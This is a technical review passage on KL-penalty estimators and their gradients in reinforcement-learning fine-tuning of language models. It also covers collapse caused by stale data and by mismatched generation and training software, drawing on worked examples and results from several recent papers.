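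Many developers chose K3 because its estimates are usually less noisy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, confirmed that K3 had a lower mean squared error than K1 in small simulations. The advantage disappears when the policy is much narrower than the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, sampled from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 to estimate its KL divergence from a standard normal, which is 1.134. With 10,000 samples, K1 came within 0.01 of the true value in all four trials, while K3 gave estimates between 0.66 and 0.98. In this example, r is occasionally so large that K3 has infinite variance, and a typical sample misses the rare values that would raise the average. The variance is finite when the vocabulary is finite and every token has some probability, but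 reinforcement learning does tend to make a policy narrower than its reference.

The KL estimate can go in the reward or in the loss. When it goes in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number, subtracts β times that number from the reward, and computes the policy gradient as usual. PPO for language models usually does this with K1. When it goes in the loss, the code adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates through it, as GRPO does with K3.

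### Why an unbiased estimate can give a wrong gradient

Let k(y) be any unbiased estimator. The KL divergence is the sum of π(y) k(y) over all y, and both factors depend on the model's weights. The product rule gives

∇KL = E[ k(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇k(y) ]

The term E[k(y) ∇log π(y)] reflects how a change in the weights alters which tokens the model samples, and E[∇k(y)] reflects how the same change alters the estimate for a given token. Putting the estimator in the reward supplies only the first term. Putting it in the loss supplies only the second, because automatic differentiation does not differentiate through the sampling step. Either placement therefore gives the full gradient only if the missing term is zero.

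Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. Gradients here are with respect to the first token's logit minus the second's, so ∇log π is 0.2 for the first token and −0.8 for the second. The true KL divergence is 0.193 and its gradient is 0.222. Training subtracts the penalty, so a positive gradient lowers the first token's probability and moves the policy towards the reference.

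| Estimator | Value for first token | Value for second token | Average | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, 0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222. When K1 is in the loss instead, the reference probability is a constant and drops out of the derivative. This leaves ∇log π, whose average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

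The derivative of K3 is (1 − r) ∇log π, which averages 0.300. This average is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which here equals 0.8 − 0.5. Using K3 in the loss therefore pulls the policy towards the reference, but with a different penalty from the one in the objective.

In this example, putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign. The policy uses the second token too little, but K3 penalises it more than the first (0.584 against 0.095), so training makes it rarer still. K1 would give it a bonus of 0.916. The sign depends on the two distributions. If the policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the reference is (0.8, 0.2), the gradient from K3 in the reward has the right sign but only 13% of the correct size. For a single token, this gradient is always the true gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, which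 in the first example is −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222.

Using K1 in the loss also adds noise, because for each sampled response it has the same effect as subtracting β from the advantage. The effect on the gradient averages to zero over responses sampled from the current policy, but at β = 1 the subtraction is as large as the verifier's reward range. On responses from another policy, the subtraction acts like a baseline that is too high by β.

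### The policy that K3 in the loss aims for

Tang and Munos tested these gradients in simulations small enough that they could calculate the exact answer. When they tried to minimise the KL divergence alone, using K1 in the loss increased the divergence, probably because the updates were pure noise that moved the parameters at random. Using K3 in the loss reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient did.

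Once a reward was added, runs with the correct gradient got closer to the optimal policy π* as the number of samples per update increased. Runs with K3 in the loss levelled off at a distance from π* and converged to the forward-KL optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues also derived.

The two optima can differ considerably at the same β, so an equal β does not mean an equal amount of regularisation. In the earlier example of a problem that the reference policy solves 20% of the time, the forward-KL optimum solves it 92% of the time at β = 0.1, and the reverse-KL optimum 99.98%. At β = 1, the forward-KL optimum has the higher success rate, 45% against 40%.

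The strength of K3 in the loss also depends partly on an arbitrary choice in how the estimator is written. Tang and Munos point out that log(π/π_ref) + λ(r − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL for any λ, since r − 1 has mean zero. When this estimate is used in the loss, its expected gradient is λ times the forward-KL gradient. K1 has λ = 0 and K3 has λ = 1, so all of K3's regularising effect comes from a term that was added only to reduce noise.

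Forward and reverse KL also differ in how they penalise text that is very unlikely under the reference. Suppose a policy chooses one token 99% of the time and divides the other 1% in the reference's proportions. If the reference gives the favoured token a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL is 13.6 nats, and if it gives one in a billion, 20.5 nats. The forward KL is 4.6 nats in both cases. K3 in the loss would therefore do less to keep the policy away from very unlikely text that a learned reward model overrates, although none of the experiments in this section tested that.

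Long responses add another error. Code commonly calculates the penalty for each token and sums the results. When this sum is in the loss, each token's term depends only on the probabilities at that token, so its gradient leaves out the token's effect on later text. For example, the first token might determine which of two continuations follows, with the policy and the reference both giving each a probability of 0.5. The policy has drifted 5 nats from the reference on the first continuation and hasn't drifted on the second. The true gradient discourages the first continuation with a derivative of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The token-by-token penalty in the loss gives an average gradient of zero at the first token, because the policy and the reference agree there. Using K1 in the reward does penalise the first token for the later drift.

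For the same reason, summing K3 over tokens does not give the exact gradient of the forward KL between whole responses. The forward KL is an average over text sampled from the reference model, but the training code uses text sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the sum does not correspond to any standard divergence between response distributions.

### Training on fresh data

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these choices in language models. They began with a toy model of binary sequences whose true gradient they could calculate. Over 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, only K1 in the reward had low bias, and K3 in the reward had the highest.

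They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The models generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each prompt, and the baseline for each response was the average reward of the other four. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for each combination of estimator and placement. At every β, using K3 in the reward caused the collapses described earlier. The other three combinations behaved as follows.

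| Setting | Gradient of the reverse KL | Training on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the loss | Closer to forward KL | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was stable only at β = 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. The paper's text lists Qwen's run at 0.1 as stable, but the caption to the learning curves lists it as unstable. The stable runs performed much like runs without a penalty, as expected, since the K1 term's gradient averages zero. The failures are consistent with the extra term adding noise, but noise alone should make larger values of β worse, and Llama was stable at 0.1 but not at 0.05.

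Models trained with K1 in the reward outperformed those trained with K3 in the loss on every evaluation. The table gives the average relative improvement. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Model | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
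| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 60. Qwen gained most outside mathematics but Llama gained most within it, which makes it hard to argue that the correct gradient is especially good at preserving other skills.

To check that the advantage came from the gradient and not from K1 itself, Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with K1 in both the reward and the loss, and with K3 in both, at β = 0.1 for 150 steps. Both combinations give the correct gradient and both beat K3 in the loss alone, so K3 is usable when its gradient is complete. K1 in the reward alone was best on mathematics, while K3 in both places was best on the other subjects.

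The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of a correct gradient from the effects of the penalty's kind and strength. Every winning setting penalises reverse KL, while K3 in the loss approximately penalises forward KL at the same β. In the example with a 20% pass rate, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.05 fails 4% of the time, while the reverse-KL optimum almost never fails. Both stable settings performed better as β fell, and 0.05 was the lowest value tried on this task, so a smaller β might have closed some of the gap for K3 in the loss.

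Measurements of the trained Qwen models are consistent with this possibility but do not prove it. The forward KL from the reference was lower with K3 in the loss, and the policy's entropy was lower with K1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues say that neither measurement directly explains the difference in performance.

The KL penalty could also make performance worse. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was trained on CodeIO, where the model has to predict a program's outputs from its inputs, or the reverse, without running it. With β = 0.1 and fresh data, the run without a KL penalty did best, and K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance. The penalty may have little to prevent when the verifier is accurate and the data is fresh.

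### Training on old data

Training on responses from older versions of the model caused instability that the KL penalty could prevent. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with asynchronous generation on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They set the asynchrony level, which controls how many updates generation may lag behind training, to 5, 10 and 20. They sampled 16 responses of up to 4,096 tokens per prompt, trained for up to 350 steps, and set β to only 0.005.

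Using the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss kept training stable in cases where it failed without a KL penalty, but using K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward did not. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at an asynchrony level of 10, and K1 in the reward again outperformed K3 in the loss on every evaluation.

A β of 0.005 can be enough because the responses were long. Over 4,096 tokens, a drift of 0.01 nats per token lowers the reward by 0.2, and a drift of 0.1 lowers it by 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. By contrast, putting K1 in the loss at this β amounts to lowering every advantage by 0.005. That is nearly the same as training without a penalty, so it is not surprising that it failed in the same runs.

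None of the four settings gives an unbiased gradient on old data. Shah and colleagues note that the token-level importance weights applied to the reward usually also apply to K1 when it is in the reward, while common implementations omit these weights for a penalty in the loss. Cao and colleagues proved that updates built on the penalised return can leave the optimum, π*, unchanged whatever policy generated the data, so a biased gradient need not move it. This may partly explain why K1 in the reward worked well.

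Results were similar when the data was only slightly old. Shah and colleagues split a batch of 1,024 into four parts and updated the model on each in turn. K1 in the reward remained stable, but K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward became more unstable than they were on fresh data. One would expect this for K1 in the loss, because the term no longer averages to zero and pushes the policy away from the data.

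A fixed reference can limit how far a model improves. Shah and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bartoldson and co-authors, say that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. With resets, as with the moving anchor in KLPO, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

### The case for K2 in the loss

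K2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its derivative, log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, averages to the correct gradient on fresh data, as the two-token example shows. Tang and Munos noted this, and Liu and colleagues recommended using either K1 in the reward or K2 in the loss on this basis.

The proof that K2 in the loss is equivalent to K1 in the reward treats the whole response as one action. If the code adds up the log-ratios of all tokens and then squares the total, K2 in the loss has the correct gradient for the response. If it squares each token's log-ratio before adding them up, it ignores the effect of early tokens on later drift, as any other token-by-token loss does, and the equivalence holds for a single token but not for a response.

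Liu and colleagues criticise using K3 in the loss because its coefficient, 1 − r, is close to the correct coefficient, −log r, only when the two policies nearly agree. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.001, the correct coefficient is 6.8, but K3's is 0.999 and can never exceed 1. If the policy gives a token 0.0001 and the reference gives it 0.5, the correct coefficient is −8.5 and K3's is about −5,000. The policy samples such a token only about once in 10,000 visits, so the pull is usually weak but occasionally huge. On average, K3's pull on each token's logit is π − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1. Training the model to imitate the reference on text the model has written gives the same average gradient. This may explain why K3 in the loss is usually stable even though some individual samples produce very large gradients.

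Liu and colleagues compared the options by training Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, putting each estimator in the loss with β = 0.5. They used GRPO with fresh data, about 7,300 mathematics prompts, and rule-based checks of format and accuracy. The table gives average benchmark scores. The general benchmarks test science and other knowledge.

| Model | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general |
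|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| K1 in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| K2 in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| K3 in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

Models trained with K1 in the loss scored about the same on mathematics as models trained without a penalty, and somewhat lower on the general benchmarks. The 7B model trained with K1 also moved suddenly further from the reference late in training, although its reward stayed similar. K2 kept the policy closer to the reference than K3 did and gave less variable rewards, which supports the claim that K2 is the stronger and steadier constraint.

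The same results give little reason to use either K2 or K3 at β = 0.5. Both scored far below the run without a penalty, and K2 scored slightly below K3 on all four averages. At that strength, a drift of only 2 nats over a whole response cancels a reward of 1, so β was probably too high to show which estimator would be better in practice. The general scores are also a weak test of whether the penalty preserves knowledge. Without a penalty, the 7B model went from 18.2 to 81.7 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A short run on mathematics can't have taught it that much science, so most of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. The penalised models stayed close to the reference model, which hadn't learned that format.

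The experiments also leave out K1 in the reward, so they don't test the paper's main theoretical claim that it performs the same as K2 in the loss. The adoption of K2 in the loss provides some indirect support. Liu and colleagues report that ProRL, a project on prolonged training, uses it together with periodic reference resets.

They also suggest a bounded alternative from the MiniMax-01 model, which uses π − π_ref as the coefficient. This coefficient lies between −1 and 1 even for a single sample. The penalty makes sense only when applied to individual tokens, because any particular long response has a tiny probability under both policies, and the coefficient for a whole response would almost always be close to zero.

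### Normalisation can change the strength of the penalty

Putting K1 in the reward causes a problem in GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose β = 0.005 and all eight responses to a prompt are correct. Their penalised rewards then differ only because of the KL penalty, perhaps by a few thousandths. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of about 1 in size, whatever the value of β, so the penalty becomes as strong on such prompts as the reward is on others.

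Shah and colleagues avoided this problem because neither of the algorithms they used divides by the standard deviation. Their results for K1 in the reward may therefore not apply directly to ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe the problem more generally, showing how this division turns rewards of 0.99999 and 1.00001 into advantages of −0.87 and +0.87. They suggest a lower limit on the standard deviation, such as 0.1. They expect the problem to be worse with learned reward models, whose scores can be nearly identical on very easy or very hard prompts.

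### Correcting for older samples

The gradient of K3 in the loss changes again when the data come from an older policy. In the two-token example, if the behaviour policy was (0.5, 0.5) and the current policy is (0.8, 0.2), K3 in the loss gives an average gradient of 0.64, compared with 0.30 on fresh data and 0.222 for the true gradient. It still points towards the reference, but it is almost three times the true gradient because the second token appears more often than it would under the current policy.

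Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify this as a mistake in GRPO's penalty and propose multiplying K3 by the importance weight w = π/π_old. If the code differentiates through w as well as K3, the gradient for each sample is

w × log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π

In the example this averages 0.222, the true value. The correction also works on fresh data, where w equals 1 but its derivative is not zero. That derivative supplies the term that K3 in the loss leaves out. If the code treats w as a constant, the correction fixes the sample proportions, but the gradient is still that of the forward KL. DeepSeek-V3.2 also multiplies K3 by an importance weight. Weights for single tokens and for whole responses still have the drawbacks described earlier.

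Zhang and colleagues build the correction into a framework called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), which covers forward and reverse KL. They also show that K3 estimates the unnormalised KL, a version of the divergence that includes a term for any difference in total probability. Both totals are 1 for ordinary probability distributions, so this term is zero.

On the mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, their best version scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty. Each test has 30 problems, so this is a gain of at most about two problems. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, their best version reached 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. Because their version also clips the importance weights and periodically updates the reference policy, the results don't show how much the corrected KL gradient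 contributed.

Liu and colleagues propose a similar correction, which converts a penalty in the loss into the equivalent coefficient in the reward and then applies PPO's importance weights and clip. One version combines the reward and the penalty before clipping, which is straightforward. The other clips them separately, but the formula as printed subtracts the smaller of the clipped and unclipped penalties when it should subtract the larger. As a result, if the policy already overuses a token and its ratio has risen above 1 + ε, the printed formula gives no gradient to bring the ratio back down, even though PPO's clip is meant to preserve that gradient.

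### Why results on K3 conflict

Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss was stable in their runs on both fresh and old data. But researchers training diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time, found K3 unstable.

One likely reason is that these models don't provide exact probabilities for a response, so training has to use approximations. An error of 5 nats in the log-ratio changes the coefficient of K1 in the reward or K2 in the loss by 5. K3 contains the ratio r, which the same error multiplies by about 150. Models that generate one token at a time have exact probabilities for each token, apart from small differences between the generation and training software, so errors of 5 nats should be very rare.

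Whether K3 is applied to single tokens or to whole responses may also matter. For single tokens, the ratio r is mostly close to 1, which keeps the estimator steady. A whole response that is 10 nats more likely under the policy than under the reference has a coefficient of 1 − e^−10, or 0.99995. Most responses would then have nearly the same coefficient, which would barely reflect how far each one is from the reference. The rest of the gradient would come only from rare responses with a very large r, which can make the estimator erratic.

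Distance from the reference model probably explains other disagreements. Near the reference, K2 and K3 in the loss give almost the same gradient for each token, so a run that stays close to it will show little difference between them. Tang and Munos report that using the correct gradient makes a significant difference when the KL divergence is large, as when a model learns to imitate one that is initially very different. Runs with a weak penalty, stale data or thousands of updates are more likely to move that far from the reference than short runs on fresh data.

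## Experiments with stale data and mismatched software

Shah and colleagues found that a small KL penalty towards the reference policy steadied asynchronous training when generation could lag by up to 20 updates. Other experiments use data more than 250 updates old, or use fresh data so that the only mismatch is between the generation and training programs. Most of these have no KL penalty towards the reference, so they show the effect of distance from the behaviour policy alone. The rewards come from verifiers, mainly on mathematics, so errors in a learned reward model don't explain the collapses.

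### How stale data destabilises a run

As a policy moves away from the behaviour policy, the importance weights of its tokens spread out, and unlikely tokens spread the most. An identity in Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, shows why. If a token's log-odds are higher by ε under the current policy than under the behaviour policy, its importance weight is

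w = p + (1 − p) e^ε

where p is its current probability. With ε = 0.5, a token with p = 0.99 has a weight of 1.006, while one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 1.58. If both have positive advantages, PPO's usual clip at 1.2 removes the gradient of the unlikely token and leaves the likely one alone.

This selective clipping lowers entropy. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximate rule in which the change in entropy is minus the learning rate times the covariance between log-probability and advantage, with the advantage of clipped tokens set to zero. Reinforcing a likely token or penalising an unlikely one therefore lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises it. In the paper's measurements, tokens with very high or very low importance weights mostly had low probabilities. A symmetric clip thus blocks updates on many unlikely tokens with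 positive advantages, which would have raised entropy.

The unlikely tokens that remain have a large effect. The gradient of log π with respect to the sampled token's own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01. PPO's clip sets no upper limit on the weight of a token with a negative advantage, so a weight of 10 multiplies its gradient by 10. Xi and colleagues found that most tokens had negative advantages and that these tokens contributed more to the loss, because the model often fails early in training and writes longer responses to hard questions.

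Large importance weights, or many updates that push in the same direction, are more likely to make gradients explode than one suggested possible cause, which is that log π goes to minus infinity as a token's probability approaches zero. The gradient of log π with respect to the logits stays bounded, since 1 − p never exceeds 1.

Negative advantages can produce exactly such a series of updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* isolates a part of the update that it calls the drift. At a given point in the text, the drift is

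−a ∇KL(μ ‖ π)

where μ is the behaviour policy and a is the average advantage there. When a is positive, the drift pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy and stops when the two agree. When a is negative, it pushes the policy away.

Suppose the behaviour policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the current policy gives each 0.5, and both have an advantage of −1. The tokens are equally bad, yet the average update pushes the first token's logit down relative to the second's with a force of 0.1. The force grows to 0.2 once the current policy reaches 0.4 and 0.6. Normalising rewards within a group doesn't prevent this, because the advantages average zero over the whole group but tend to be negative after a mistake. Exact importance weights cancel this drift at each token, but clipping or truncating the weights restores some of it.

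### Experiments that vary staleness

Xi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO at several levels of staleness. The stale data came from repeated updates on the same batch and from long responses generated in turn by several checkpoints. Training on fresh data was stable. As staleness increased, entropy fell faster, clipping removed more tokens, gradients exploded, and training could collapse suddenly. Their objective has no KL penalty towards a reference model.

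Experiments that changed the upper and lower clipping limits separately support their account. Raising the upper limit, which admits more low-probability tokens with positive advantages, improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy. Lowering the lower limit, which admits more low-probability tokens with negative advantages, hurt performance and made entropy collapse faster.

Their method, BAPO, adjusts both limits at every update. It starts them at 0.6 and 1.2 and raises them in small steps, to at most 0.9 and 3.0, until tokens with positive advantages supply at least 40% of the loss. Its training curves were steadier than GRPO's, but a 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points in final accuracy on AIME 2024 and 3.3 on AIME 2025, which is at most one problem on each 30-problem test.

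In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) controlled staleness more precisely. They generated responses with the current policy, stored them, and trained on each one once, k updates later. Every batch supplied four updates, so k = 0 means a staleness of 0 to 3 and k = 256 means 256 to 259. During the first 256 updates of the stale runs, all the data came from the starting model. They trained six models on mathematics for about 4,000 updates each, without a KL penalty.

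With the usual clip, GRPO kept learning on the oldest data, but more slowly and to a lower accuracy. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks for GRPO and for M2PO, the method that Zheng, Zhao and Chen propose.

| Model | GRPO, k = 0 | GRPO, k = 256 | M2PO, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
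| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so the table shows each run's peak performance. Only the learning curves show whether training was stable.

Without the clip, runs on data 256 updates old at first learned faster than the clipped runs and sometimes matched training on fresh data, but they eventually collapsed. The old responses evidently still contained useful information that the clip discarded. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the clip removed 1.22% of tokens at k = 256 and 0.05% at k = 0. The tokens it removed most often included words that start or connect steps of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify".

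Zheng, Zhao and Chen argue that the early success occurs because the gradient is unbiased without the clip. But token-level weights do not correct for the text before each token, and Li and Liu (2025) show that the resulting bias can grow with the square of the response's length. Weights for the whole response remove this bias but reintroduce the curse of horizon.

M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization) considers only the tokens that PPO might clip, those whose probability has already moved in the direction of their advantage. It averages the squared logarithm of their importance weights and drops the most extreme tokens until the average is at most 0.04. That average is twice the K2 estimator, with the behaviour policy in place of the reference, so the limit corresponds to about 0.02 nats per token. PPO's clip limits each token to a change of about 0.2 in log-probability, whereas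 M2PO allows a root-mean-square change of 0.2 across the batch. On the 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO dropped only 0.06% of tokens. A much larger threshold brought the collapse back.

Four other methods for off-policy data (CISPO, TOPR, GPPO and AReaL) did badly on Llama-3.2-3B at the same staleness, and most broke down early. None was designed for data that old. M2PO also matched GRPO trained on fresh data in a coding test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

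*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also reports strong early learning on stale data when the clip is relaxed, from [0.8, 1.2] to [0, 5]. It traces the later collapse to tokens with negative advantages that have already become much less likely under the current policy. The damaging updates came from the text after such a token, probably because later tokens can have weights near 1, and so still be penalised at full strength, even though the current policy would hardly ever reach them.

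*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that even moderate staleness reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, which fell under GRPO, DAPO and GSPO as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. The paper's method, which checks whether each old token could still count as a sample from the current policy, accepted 80% to 95% of tokens across this range. Most stale data is therefore close to on-policy data, and the remaining tokens cause the difficulty. Both of these experiments varied clipping or staleness, not the KL penalty.

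*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that all random seeds collapsed in the same batch of generated data, after nearly identical learning curves, which suggests that collapse isn't due to chance in sampling. *On the Origin and Evolution* cites a finding by Song and co-authors that collapse under staleness scales with the product of staleness and learning rate. If so, halving the learning rate should allow roughly twice the staleness.

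### Collapse on data that should be fresh

A run that makes a single update from each new batch should have no off-policy data. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four failed GRPO runs, including some that made only one update per batch. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason over several turns using tools. Each step used 64 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The nominally on-policy runs made one update from all 1,024 responses, while the off-policy runs made four updates from 256 responses each. In both kinds of run, training went well for a while, then the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed.

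Standard fixes didn't help. Because even the simpler on-policy runs had failed, Liu, Li and colleagues suspected that the mismatch between the generation and training programs was the cause. The settings they list beside the reward curves don't include a KL coefficient, so the four runs can't show whether a KL penalty would have helped. They also didn't do a control run with matching programs. They have since revised their post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures.

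*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the missing control by making the generation and training programs give bit-for-bit identical probabilities. Computer arithmetic rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. The researchers built a generation program, VeXact, that runs the same model code as the training program and fixes the order of operations. The control runs differ from the ordinary runs only in the generation program.

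The cleanest test used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch, no clip and no KL penalty in the objective. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on mathematics. With vLLM, a widely used generation program, the run improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

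The mismatch that caused this was small on average. During the smaller model's training, the two programs gave nearly the same probabilities for most tokens, but for a few the log-probabilities differed by about 1, so the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. In one example, the two programs ranked different tokens as most likely even though their weights were identical.

GRPO also failed, even though it clips the probability ratio. The researchers tested two ways of obtaining the old probability in PPO's ratio, again without a reference penalty.

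| Generation program and source of old probabilities | Training reward of Qwen3-1.7B under GRPO |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM, old probabilities recomputed by the trainer | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovers, then collapses to near zero after about step 1,665 |
| vLLM, old probabilities recorded at generation | Falls to about 0.4 but doesn't reach zero |

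When the trainer recomputes the probabilities, clipping does not account for the mismatch, because it compares the trainer's current probability with the trainer's earlier one. The estimated KL between the current and old policies is the usual warning sign, but in that run it stayed close to the control run's value for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

Recording the probabilities at generation gives the ratio the right denominator, but the trainer still computes the numerator and the gradient. The researchers suggest that the optimiser then improves the trainer's version of the policy without improving the version that generates text. To check this, they counted the tokens whose log-probability moved against the direction of their advantage after an update. Over the first 10 steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens did so with vLLM and none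 did with VeXact. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that these tokens caused the later decline.

Runs with other random seeds, another data set and a small Llama model gave similar results. The experiments show that mismatch alone can make a run collapse, but not that it caused the four failures on Qwen3-14B-Base, or how often it is the main cause elsewhere.

### Rounding, feedback or the learning rate

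Researchers disagree about what makes the mismatch dangerous, partly because they have measured different things.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) treats the mismatch as a problem of numerical precision and recommends replacing BF16, the number format most developers use, with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 devotes more of them to precision, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large. In the paper's experiments, the switch removed nearly all of the mismatch and made training more stable. However, FP16 has a narrower range, so very large values are more likely to overflow and very small ones are more likely to round to zero.

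Rounding explains the disagreements less completely in mixture-of-experts models. Yu and colleagues found that it accounts for the many small disagreements, while the rare, extreme ones come largely from the two programs sending a token to different experts. Disagreements were more extreme when the experts differed at more layers.

*On the Origin and Evolution* emphasises how bias in one update feeds into the next. Like the Qwen team's factored importance weight, it separates the gap between the programs (the "numerical discrepancy") from the effect of staleness (the "policy lag"). In its experiments, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, so it biased each update by about the same amount. The policy lag grew, because the bias it caused in each update made the next lag larger.

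In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) emphasise optimisation. They found that gradient noise and mismatch rose together during training, and argue that the mismatch depends on where the model is in weight space. Smaller updates reduced the mismatch. They propose a schedule that lowers the learning rate as the noise increases, starting when response length surges.

The last two accounts conflict over whether the numerical part grows, possibly because the training runs differed in length and type. *On the Origin and Evolution* measured only 40 steps, on dense models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and deliberately studied runs that hadn't collapsed. A discrepancy that is constant over those steps could grow later, as a model nears collapse.

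VeXact stabilised training by removing the numerical gap at an unchanged learning rate. Lowering the learning rate also stabilised training, even though generation and training still used different programs. These results make sense if collapse requires both a gap and updates large enough to amplify it. Running VeXact and vLLM at several learning rates would test this.

### Which corrections work for which source

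A correction that works for numerical mismatch may fail for staleness. *On the Origin and Evolution* compares several corrections on Qwen3-0.6B, trained on the Countdown number puzzle for 40 steps. One set of runs generated text with weights rounded to 8 bits. In another, the generation program kept its initial weights throughout, so staleness rose to about 40 updates. None of the update rules penalises moving away from a reference model. The table gives test accuracy.

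| Correction | 8-bit generation | Stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO's clip | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated weights with centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The starting model scored 8.2% and on-policy training reached 46.5%. The test had only 64 puzzles, so the small differences in the first column mean little, but the differences in the second column are large.

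Score centring, which the study takes from work by Marek and Ryabinin, removes the drift. It subtracts the average of ∇log π under the behaviour policy from each token's ∇log π, as Zhang's token-level version of KLPO does. In the example of two equally bad tokens, this reduces the average update to zero. The centred update still depends on how often the behaviour policy chooses each token, which matters little when the gap is small and numerical but a great deal once the policy has moved. Importance weights correct those frequencies, so combining them with score centring worked best on stale data among these methods.

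PPO failed on stale data in these runs, where the clip compared the current policy with the trainer's weights just before each batch rather than with the older weights that had generated the text. PPO did not fail on stale data in Marek and Ryabinin's own experiments, and the study attributes the difference to this choice of comparison. Clipping against the more recent weights can allow a long series of small updates that move the policy away from the one that generated the data.

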